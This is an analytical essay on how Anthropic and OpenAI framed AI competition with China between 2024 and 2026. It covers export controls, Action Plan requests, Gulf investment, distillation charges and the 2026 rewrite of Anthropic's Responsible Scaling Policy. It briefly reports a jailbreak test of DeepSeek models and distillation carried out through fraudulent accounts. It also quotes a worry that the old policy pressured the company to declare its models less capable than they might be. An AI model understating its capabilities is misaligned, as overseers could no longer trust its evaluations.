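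If China gets the chips, the world is "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. Amodei thought a balance between them might not last, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a huge industrial base. Equal AI could therefore still leave it with "a commanding lead on the global stage". Brockman, by contrast, had hoped in 2016 that many similar AIs would balance each other.

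Amodei wrote that if China didn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar" for at least a while, with only the United States and its allies having such models. He said this temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. He added in a footnote that the aim was to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that they should still share in the medical and scientific benefits.

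On this account, a tie is close to a defeat, so it is very hard for either country to feel safe. If Chinese leaders reason the same way, they will also want a clear lead, and the two countries cannot both have one.

A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an online discussion of the essay, raised a more practical objection, that China could steal the first such models almost as soon as they existed, though it might lack the chips to run them at scale. A week later, Amodei told an interviewer that keeping the best models from foreign governments for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves.

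### Whether a race was inevitable

In an interview published on 5 February, Schneider (2025), host of the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, asked Amodei how someone who had warned for years about racing had come to support export controls. Amodei answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He said that if the United States and China were level at every stage, both would have every reason to go as fast as possible. Opponents of American safety laws argued that slowing down would let China jump ahead, and he called that argument "absolutely correct".

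Amodei saw export controls as a way for America to stay ahead without rushing. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, he said, while holding back an adversary leaves more. With a two-year lead, America could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner had used the same two figures the previous June. Amodei admitted that the plan "may be futile", and he didn't think a lead of more than two years was feasible.

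Schneider then asked whether the race to the top could work with China as it was meant to among Western companies. Amodei said that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", and that even the threat of a law helps, because regulators are likely to go after whichever company looks irresponsible. He said the United States and China had only "Hobbesian international anarchy" between them, with no authority above either side. He favored trying to cooperate, but thought treaties might make things perhaps 10% safer. He said that by default the two countries would "race to build it as fast as they can".

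He didn't quite call this inevitable. He said truly convincing evidence that AI threatened every country might change it, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing such evidence should be their "number one task". That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to stop, though elsewhere in the interview he was happy to act on a forecast about Chinese military power that also rested on incomplete evidence.

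The older fear of careless laboratories hadn't gone away. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models would give out information about biological weapons, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think the model was dangerous yet, and he hoped DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's safety methods. He said he objected to the government that DeepSeek and Chinese researchers had to answer to, not to the company or the researchers themselves. He said his view would be "completely different" if China had become more liberal.

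Amodei told Schneider that he had long thought it important to keep America ahead and was only now talking about it. His 2023 testimony partly supports his claim to have long held this view, though at that time he wanted the lead to give the United States room to impose strict rules at home.

### Why a foreign state is a different kind of rival

A government can license a careless laboratory, inspect it or take its product off the market, but it has no such powers over a foreign state. Persuasion is also weaker, because the recruits, customers and journalists who drive the race to the top have little influence over the Chinese government.

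This removes most of *g*, the term in the inequality for joining a race that represents the improvement from a rival's copying. The case for racing then depends almost entirely on winning.

Safety rules don't necessarily help China, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025. It outlined an American strategy of preserving the lead in compute, protecting secrets from spies and competing hard in applying AI. A law that makes companies test their models doesn't conflict with any of these, unless the tests are very slow.

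The change also raises enmity, which in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is the dislike of a rival's *safe* victory. Fear that a rival will cause an accident doesn't raise enmity, but fear that it will establish a permanent dictatorship brings enmity close to 1. The higher the enmity, the less safety a given lead allows.

Some people who took the race seriously doubted that the rivalry should be so hostile. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* questions how much would be lost if China won and calls the usual argument for racing "sloppy". It also criticizes the argument's supporters for showing too little regret about racing, which it says they should be trying to escape.

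The follower's enmity limits the leader's safety more directly than the leader's own, because the follower decides whether to gamble on catching up. If America is ahead, the risk depends on how bad an American victory looks to Beijing. Amodei's "carrot" should make it look better. He told Schneider that American companies could rent AI to China for developing drugs or producing energy while blocking military uses, and that the plan could not be just to "crush our adversaries". But in *Machines of Loving Grace* he hoped to give citizens of repressive countries an AI that could help them undermine their rulers and that "dictators are powerless to block". To accept his offer, the Chinese Communist Party would have to stop competing with the people who wanted to distribute that AI. Aschenbrenner's deal would be easier for Beijing to accept because it promised non-interference, but it would leave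 in power the dictatorship he was so afraid of.

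## 2025: the same rival, different requests to Washington

By early 2025 both companies wanted democracies to reach AGI before China did, but they disagreed on how the American government should respond. In February the White House science office asked for ideas for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March and OpenAI (2025) a week later.

### Two lists for the Action Plan

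Both companies used the administration's language of dominance. OpenAI opened with a line from Trump's executive order about "America's global dominance", and Anthropic wanted America to remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". But their requests differed, and some had much more to do with China than others.

| Subject | OpenAI's request | Its tie to China | Anthropic's request | Its tie to China |
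|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Federal protection from state rules on frontier models | Direct | None | |
| Copyright | Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Direct | None | |
| Energy | Faster permits, power lines, public finance | Direct | 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Indirect, through developers moving abroad |
| Chip exports | Easier sales to friendly countries, strict controls on China | Direct | Tighter controls and action on smuggling | Direct |
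| Testing | A voluntary federal scheme | Partial | Government capacity to test any powerful model | Partial |

OpenAI listed state laws among China's strategic advantages. State legislators had introduced at least 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI argued that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. It proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which companies would work with the federal government on AI risks. In return, they would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, like those in California's SB 1047, a safety bill the governor had vetoed in 2024.

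Lawyers call it preemption when a national law overrides state ones. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), preemption could eliminate all the pending bills instantly. OpenAI's request was narrower, since most of those bills presumably had little to do with frontier models. OpenAI didn't estimate how long the laws would delay American developers, so it's impossible to tell whether China would gain a week or a year.

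OpenAI pushed the China argument hardest on copyright. American courts had not settled whether developers may train models on books and articles without permission, and OpenAI wanted the government to defend the practice as fair use. If Chinese developers had "unfettered access to data" and American ones did not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". That seems exaggerated, because OpenAI also described energy, chips, talent and money as important. And even if American companies need the data, they could pay for it. Senator Brian Schatz said at a hearing in May, "we got to pay people for their knowledge" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, official record, 2025). Anthropic did not mention copyright, although authors were suing it over the same practice.

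Both companies wanted far more electricity. Anthropic predicted that by 2027 training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts. OpenAI asked for a National Transmission Highway Act, because power lines can take ten years or more to complete. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that China's authoritarian system had let the country expand its energy supply very quickly, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*.

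Anthropic instead worried that American developers who couldn't get enough power at home might move to authoritarian countries that were already courting them with cheap energy. A foreign government could then steal their models or use its control of the site to coerce them. Anthropic didn't name the countries, but its footnote cites two articles about data centers in the Middle East.

On chips, both companies were responding to the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued in January. It sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced chips the middle tier could buy. Buyers in that tier could order just under 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. About 30 such orders would match the 50,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly had. Anthropic wanted a lower limit on orders without review and more money for enforcement. It also wanted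 anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries before they could host more than 50,000 American chips, and an end to sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one and remove the caps there, so that as much of the world as possible would build on American technology. The two companies were fairly close on China itself. OpenAI suggested that the government could extend its controls to chips needed to run models at scale and for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Anthropic objected to the H20 for much the same reason.

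Anthropic asked for less on testing than Amodei had in 2023. It wanted the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, and build up the government's own ability to assess any model, "foreign or domestic". Tests would become compulsory only if there was evidence of critical risks to national security. Anthropic's example was the poor result of DeepSeek's R1 in its tests on biological weapons. But it also reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help with parts of such work, so its case for testing didn't depend on China. OpenAI wanted testing to be voluntary and to include checks on foreign models for back doors.

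OpenAI mostly asked for help going faster, and Anthropic put more effort into slowing China. In both cases somebody else would bear much of the cost. Authors would lose from the copyright policy OpenAI wanted, and Nvidia would lose sales under the chip policy Anthropic wanted. Both companies may have been sincere, but a shared fear can't explain why their requests were so different.

### Altman's return to the Senate

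In May 2023 Altman told Congress that AI urgently needed regulation. When he testified again on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America adopted a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the session a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders, including Altman.

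When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, and that some policy was good. But he said he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works." He also supported outside testing. Another senator asked whether the country needed NIST, its standards agency, to set AI standards. Altman said it could be helpful but wasn't needed, while the three other witnesses said yes.

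Part of Altman's reason was that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". Senator Eric Schmitt thought it might be two to six months for language models. A three-month approval process could use up at least half of that lead, and Altman said long European procedures already delayed OpenAI's releases there. Such delays are a real drawback, but Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, also told the senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI while Trump was in office. Someone who expects AGI in under four years has at least as much reason to want inspectors quickly.

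The witnesses also described winning as getting the rest of the world to use American technology. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the most important factor was whose technology other countries adopted, because 78% of people live outside China and the United States. Altman wanted everyone on the "U.S. stack", from American chips up to products like ChatGPT, and acknowledged that he was "talking my book a little bit".

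A company wins this sort of race by selling more. Altman and Amodei had warned about a different race, in which the first country to build AGI might gain lasting dominance. If that happened, an earlier lead in market share would hardly matter. The money and users from a popular product help a company build better models, but this is a much weaker reason to fear coming second.

### The fight over state laws

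Cruz told the hearing that he would soon introduce a bill to "prevent needless state overregulation". Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI's March proposal had been much narrower.

Amodei opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* article in June. He sympathised with people who worried about competition with China, and said he had supported chip controls for that reason. But he thought AI was changing too fast to ban state rules for ten years, and he wanted a national law requiring developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks. Without one, he argued, a moratorium would leave the country with neither state nor national rules.

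On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a margin too wide for Anthropic to claim much of the credit. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that would make large developers publish their safety plans. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they feared China, but only OpenAI treated state safety laws as an advantage for China.

### Nvidia's objection

The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025. In May Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American export controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers the motivation and government support to develop faster. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" after Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live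 lobsters.

Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, told the Senate that if American technology is hard to get, buyers in other countries will "choose what is available", even if it is Chinese.

In July the administration decided to allow H20 sales again. When the administration published the Action Plan that month, Anthropic welcomed the sections on energy and testing but said strict export controls were still crucial. It answered Nvidia that the H20 would relieve a serious shortage of AI chips in China, and that buying American chips would not persuade the Chinese Communist Party to stop trying to make its own.

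Huang claimed that the controls speed up China's chip programme, which can be true even though China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before them. Anthropic and Nvidia may both be right, over different periods. Stopping sales leaves Chinese laboratories short of chips almost immediately, while building new factories and learning to run them well takes years. If powerful AI arrives in 2026 or 2027, as Anthropic expected, China will be short of chips when it matters most. Nvidia's objection is much stronger if powerful AI arrives in 2040, because China may have plenty of its own chips by then. Both companies also had money at stake, since Nvidia wanted the sales and Anthropic competes with the laboratories that would have used the chips.

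### Democratic AI in Abu Dhabi

The day before Altman's testimony, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help other governments build data centers and spread "democratic AI". OpenAI said this included people's freedom to choose how they use AI, "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control", and a free market. It contrasted this with authoritarian AI that would "consolidate power".

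The first partner was the United Arab Emirates. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 and several others, and expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The UAE would also invest in OpenAI's American data centers and make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI described the program as "rooted in democratic values". Sherwood News noted that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies with a history of human rights violations.

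OpenAI's definition of democratic AI doesn't mention elections, so a monarchy could in theory meet it. But OpenAI's own test was whether rulers would be prevented from using AI to increase their control, and the announcement did not explain what would stop the UAE's rulers from doing so. OpenAI's March submission helps explain how the UAE could qualify. It let a country join the top tier by committing to democratic principles and deploying AI in ways that "promote more freedoms for their citizens", and it put China and a small group of countries aligned with it in the bottom tier. In practice, a government's relationship with Beijing seems to have mattered more than how it treated its own people.

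Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the programme by arguing that most countries couldn't afford to develop a competitor themselves and that it would help them determine their own future in AI (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also said it was working with the American officials who oversee export controls and had developed the UAE agreement in close coordination with the US government.

Several witnesses at the Senate hearing made a better argument, that countries denied American AI would turn to China. This applies the old case for building AGI to a data center, on the grounds that the Gulf will get AI anyway and had better get it from us. As before, the argument's strength depends on how realistic the alternative is. Amodei and Pottinger had argued in January that China could hardly make enough AI chips for itself. If so, it couldn't have supplied a site as big as Abu Dhabi's any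 time soon. Smith told the senators that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised chips, but even if he was right, a few of those would be a poor substitute for a gigawatt of American ones.

Large Gulf data centers also posed a risk similar to what Anthropic had warned about in March. They could give a foreign government physical access to valuable chips and models, though how much access depends on what OpenAI keeps there and how well it protects the site.

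### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic needed money too. In 2024 it had refused Saudi investment on national security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. On 20 July 2025 Amodei told his staff in a Slack message, which *WIRED* obtained, that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

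He explained that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that staying at the frontier without it would be "substantially harder" (quoted in Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*). According to The American Bazaar, he also wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

*WIRED* also reported that Amodei still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because the host governments could use them for military power or as leverage over democracies. He wanted Gulf investment that gave the investors no control of that kind. He conceded that they could still gain some influence if Anthropic hoped for more money later. He would have preferred that no AI company take the money, but competitors were taking it, and he thought Anthropic would be at a disadvantage if it refused.

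The distinction between taking money and handing over chips is reasonable, since a shareholder with a small stake can't seize a data center or copy a model. But the memo is awkward for Amodei, who nine months earlier had proposed an entente of democracies to keep authoritarian states from setting the terms. He was now helping two of them profit from the technology, and the competitors he worried about falling behind were mainly American. OpenAI mattered much more to this decision than China did. Anthropic had put its original argument, that a careful company has to stay at the frontier, ahead of its newer one about authoritarian governments.

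### The customers Anthropic turned away

Anthropic did give up some revenue over China. It and OpenAI already refused to serve customers inside the country, but Chinese companies could get around this through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, barred any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places Anthropic didn't serve. The Decoder reported that the rule also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

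Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of where it operates or what its staff want. It also worried that such customers would use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. In 2026, Anthropic made much more specific accusations about distillation.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) says an Anthropic executive discussed the cost of the ban with the *Financial Times*. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could reduce revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic was making a little over $5 billion a year, so losing even $200 million would have cost it nearly 4% of its revenue. Its willingness to risk that loss is better evidence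 of sincerity than anything in its March submission, because the main request there would have cost Nvidia money instead. But the estimate is Anthropic's own, and the ban also made it harder for potential competitors to learn from Claude.

Two days before it announced the ban, Anthropic had reported raising $13 billion from investors that included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The two decisions don't formally conflict, since the ban applied to customers under majority control and the fund was a minority investor. But Anthropic would not sell Claude to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore because its owners might have to answer to an authoritarian government, and the Qatari fund belonged to one, whatever the size of its stake.

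## January to August 2026: a lead over China as the goal

On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper arguing that if the United States and its allies act now, they may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China in the abilities of their best models. Anthropic thought the lead at the time was at least several months. Amodei had said in February 2025 that a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible, so the company was now aiming for roughly the largest lead he considered possible. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out that the paper came out during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip exports.

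### How China keeps up with fewer chips

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American labs release models that China cannot match until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

Anthropic thinks compute will mostly decide which version comes true. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The second comparison is more useful because Nvidia sells chips worldwide and Chinese developers don't rely on Huawei alone.

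Chinese models are only months behind, which is odd if the advantage is anywhere near that large. Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese researchers are talented, but thinks they have stayed close mainly by getting around American restrictions. Some of the chips are smuggled. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Amodei had guessed in January 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion, and the amount in this case falls between the two.

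Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This is apparently legal, because American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use from another country. The remaining method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

This explanation is hard to disprove because it would fit either outcome. Chinese labs could fall behind because the controls work, or keep up because the controls have loopholes. A fair test would be to close the loopholes and see whether Chinese models still kept pace, but nobody has done that. Executives at leading Chinese labs say that a shortage of chips is holding them back, which gives Anthropic some evidence. But they want to buy more chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage.

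### The distillation charges

On 23 February, Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic already barred Chinese-owned customers, so it said the three had gained access through resellers. These resellers ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

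MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, roughly 1% of the total. DeepSeek asked Claude in some of these for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

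OpenAI made a similar charge the same month, telling the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

Anthropic said it had identified the three companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders mostly have to trust its conclusion.

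Anthropic also used the charges to defend export controls. It argued that people who didn't know about distillation wrongly took fast Chinese progress as proof that clever engineering could make up for a lack of chips. This argument may hold for MiniMax, but it is less convincing for DeepSeek, whose success had started the debate. DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was tiny, and in January 2025 Amodei had said its low costs were roughly in line with the normal trend. But a model can learn a lot from a small number of well-chosen examples, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI.

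It wasn't clear that any of this was illegal. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. In May Anthropic suggested that Congress clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, so it presumably thought the law was unclear.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, doubted that Anthropic was the right company to complain, since it had recently settled for $1.5 billion over accusations of pirating half a million books. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect whether distillation weakens export controls. Ding also cited Nathan Lambert's argument that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI development. This problem is more serious, because Anthropic itself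 calls distillation a common and legitimate technique, and a badly written law could catch American companies that use it properly.

Distillation also made Anthropic more worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It argued that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that once a developer publishes such a model, no government can control where it goes. Users can also remove any safeguards an open-weight model has. The freedom to alter models can be useful too. Ding gave the example of the American start-up Perplexity, which could offer a version of DeepSeek's R1 with additional training to remove its censorship because DeepSeek had published the model. Anthropic also noted that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones to themselves. If that continues, the danger from Chinese open-weight models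 should shrink, at least at the frontier.

### What a lead would buy

In the May paper, Anthropic asked Washington for three things. It wanted stricter controls and more money to enforce them, covering smuggled chips, foreign data centers and chipmaking equipment. It wanted the government to punish distillation attacks and make it easier for American labs to share information about them. It also wanted the Trump administration to keep promoting exports of American AI, which OpenAI had championed more than Anthropic had in 2025.

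Granting these requests would help Anthropic's business. Its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips and find Claude harder to copy, and Anthropic would gain customers abroad. The requests could still be right, but they are weaker evidence of sincerity than its 2025 ban on Chinese-owned customers, which cost it revenue.

Anthropic objected to calling the competition a "race", because the word "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It expected a continuing contest over whose values and rules would shape AI. But elsewhere in the paper it described the competition as "in large part a race for compute" and hoped that democracies would be "winning in 2028".

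The objection matters because much of the case for racing depends on the race having a finish line. If the race never ends, a country that falls behind can recover, but the leader has a much harder time knowing when to slow down. Aschenbrenner had wanted America to use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, and without a finish line it is unclear when that moment would be.

Anthropic argues that a lead in compute grows by itself. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and better models then help to build their successors. Anthropic concludes that 2026 may be America's "breakaway opportunity" and that the chance won't last long. Its argument brings back something like a finish line, a point after which China could no longer catch up, even if nobody can say when it will come.

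Anthropic also thinks a lead would make AI safer. It warns that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent precautions, and governments may not regulate them for fear of falling behind. In 2023 it worried about the same pressure on "corporations or nations" in general, but by 2026 its main examples of careless developers were Chinese.

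It had some evidence for this. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tested models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

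That is a big difference, and the testers had no AI model of their own to sell, though they worked for a government competing with China. The DeepSeek model was about a year old by the time Anthropic cited it. Anthropic also cited an independent April assessment of Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.5, which found that the model refused dangerous weapons-related requests far less often than American models.

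Chinese labs do seem to take less care, but the figures don't show that falling further behind would make them more careful. They might cut even more corners to catch up. A longer lead would mainly delay the arrival of a dangerous Chinese model, giving everyone else more time to prepare. The benefit is clearest in cybersecurity. In April Anthropic had given selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their 2025 monthly average. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had made those repairs. Ding saw some validity in this because Chinese rules might require a lab to report vulnerabilities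 to the government first, though he noted the rules are ambiguous.

Ding was much more sceptical that a large American lead would be safer in general. He quoted the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but the passage he chose is mostly about adding teams to a race rather than how far ahead the leader is. In the same model, when everyone can see everyone's capability, a bigger gap lets the leader take more precautions. His better objection was that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety. In that version of the model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, so new controls that doubled both the lead and the enmity would not make the leader any safer. Anthropic expected the opposite, that China would be most willing to talk about safety when America was far ahead.

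Ding also attacked Anthropic's timing, complaining that Amodei had predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 and that the company had now moved the date to 2028. This is a little unfair, since Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. Ding's broader argument was that new technologies change the balance of power slowly. Anthropic claimed that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", but Ding's research found that electricity transformed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to have its effect, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls look much less attractive.

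A reader replied that Ding had barely considered recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of building the next AI. Ding had addressed it briefly, using an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and Ding expected a whole economy or army to take far longer to adapt. His argument is about how fast people can change the way they work, so it would be less reassuring if AI systems could do most of the adapting themselves.

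### Democracies and AI companies as dangers

Anthropic wrote in the May paper that responsibility for AI "should rest with democratically elected governments". Amodei had been less trusting in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he counted democracies and AI companies, as well as authoritarian states, among the possible dangers.

Amodei's main demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He supported using it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The Decoder reported that he was more hesitant about autonomous weapons, mainly because too few people might have their "fingers on the button". Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with enough autonomous drones wouldn't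 need their consent.

Amodei had said very little about such abuses when he proposed his entente of democracies in 2024. His worry about AI companies goes back further, to OpenAI's founders, who wanted to stop any one company from controlling AGI. Anthropic was now plausibly one of the companies to worry about, and later in 2026 it reported a valuation of $965 billion.

Amodei thought the matter urgent because, as he wrote in the essay, AI might be more capable than everyone in only one or two years (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Some critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* credited Amodei with asking for transparency laws but objected that he treated the commercial race as a force of nature, when leaders like him had chosen it. That objection challenges the oldest premise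 in the argument, that someone will build the technology whatever a careful company does.

Other critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Within weeks, however, the two were openly disputing how the military could use Claude. Anthropic would not allow its use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In response, the Pentagon stopped using Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

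Anthropic had given up government business to keep to a principle that Amodei had published about a month earlier. It gained some popularity, as Claude went to the top of Apple's App Store chart. But the military still got a frontier model from a less restrictive developer, as one would expect from the argument about a worse rival, except that both this developer and the government whose conduct was in question were American. The dispute did not change Anthropic's view of China. In the May paper it praised officials in the same department for drawing attention to distillation.

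### When Anthropic would slow down

The day after it published the distillation charges, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm until it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations, depending on what its competitors are doing.

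| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has "a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
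| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind | No promise to delay |

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a "highly capable" model is one that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic does not say how many months would make a lead "significant", and it judges for itself whether it has one.

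OpenAI's 2018 Charter made no promise about the last situation in the table, and eight years later Anthropic made none either, though both companies feared that situation most. Anthropic was willing to slow down if it was well ahead, or if all its close rivals were careful.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards in the old policy, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing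 development* reported that Amodei and Hassabis had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of his personal views. He wrote that the old policy had created enormous pressure to declare models less capable than they might be, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to pause. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. This is a good argument against the old rule, but it is also worrying, because Anthropic judges its own models.

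The old commitment had never been absolute. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say the real change is that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if others were careless, and now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others are careful or it has a clear lead. They disliked the change at first but came to think it was better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it probably wouldn't keep.

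Some people had not known about the exceptions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky acknowledged that this impression had been easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. In April the company added that it might also pause in other situations. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so but still does not promise to.

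### Which competitors

The terms on delay refer to "competitors" and "other relevant AI developers" without naming any company or country. Karnofsky wrote that some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, but he declined to name them. But the policy calls for countries to harmonize their rules to avoid "a race to the bottom", so Anthropic was not thinking only of American developers.

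The terms probably cover both American and Chinese labs. American companies matter first because they are closest to Anthropic. But Anthropic estimated that the best Chinese models were only several months behind, so a Chinese lab might also "soon develop" a model as good as Anthropic's. Anthropic would then have to delay only if it were well ahead of both.

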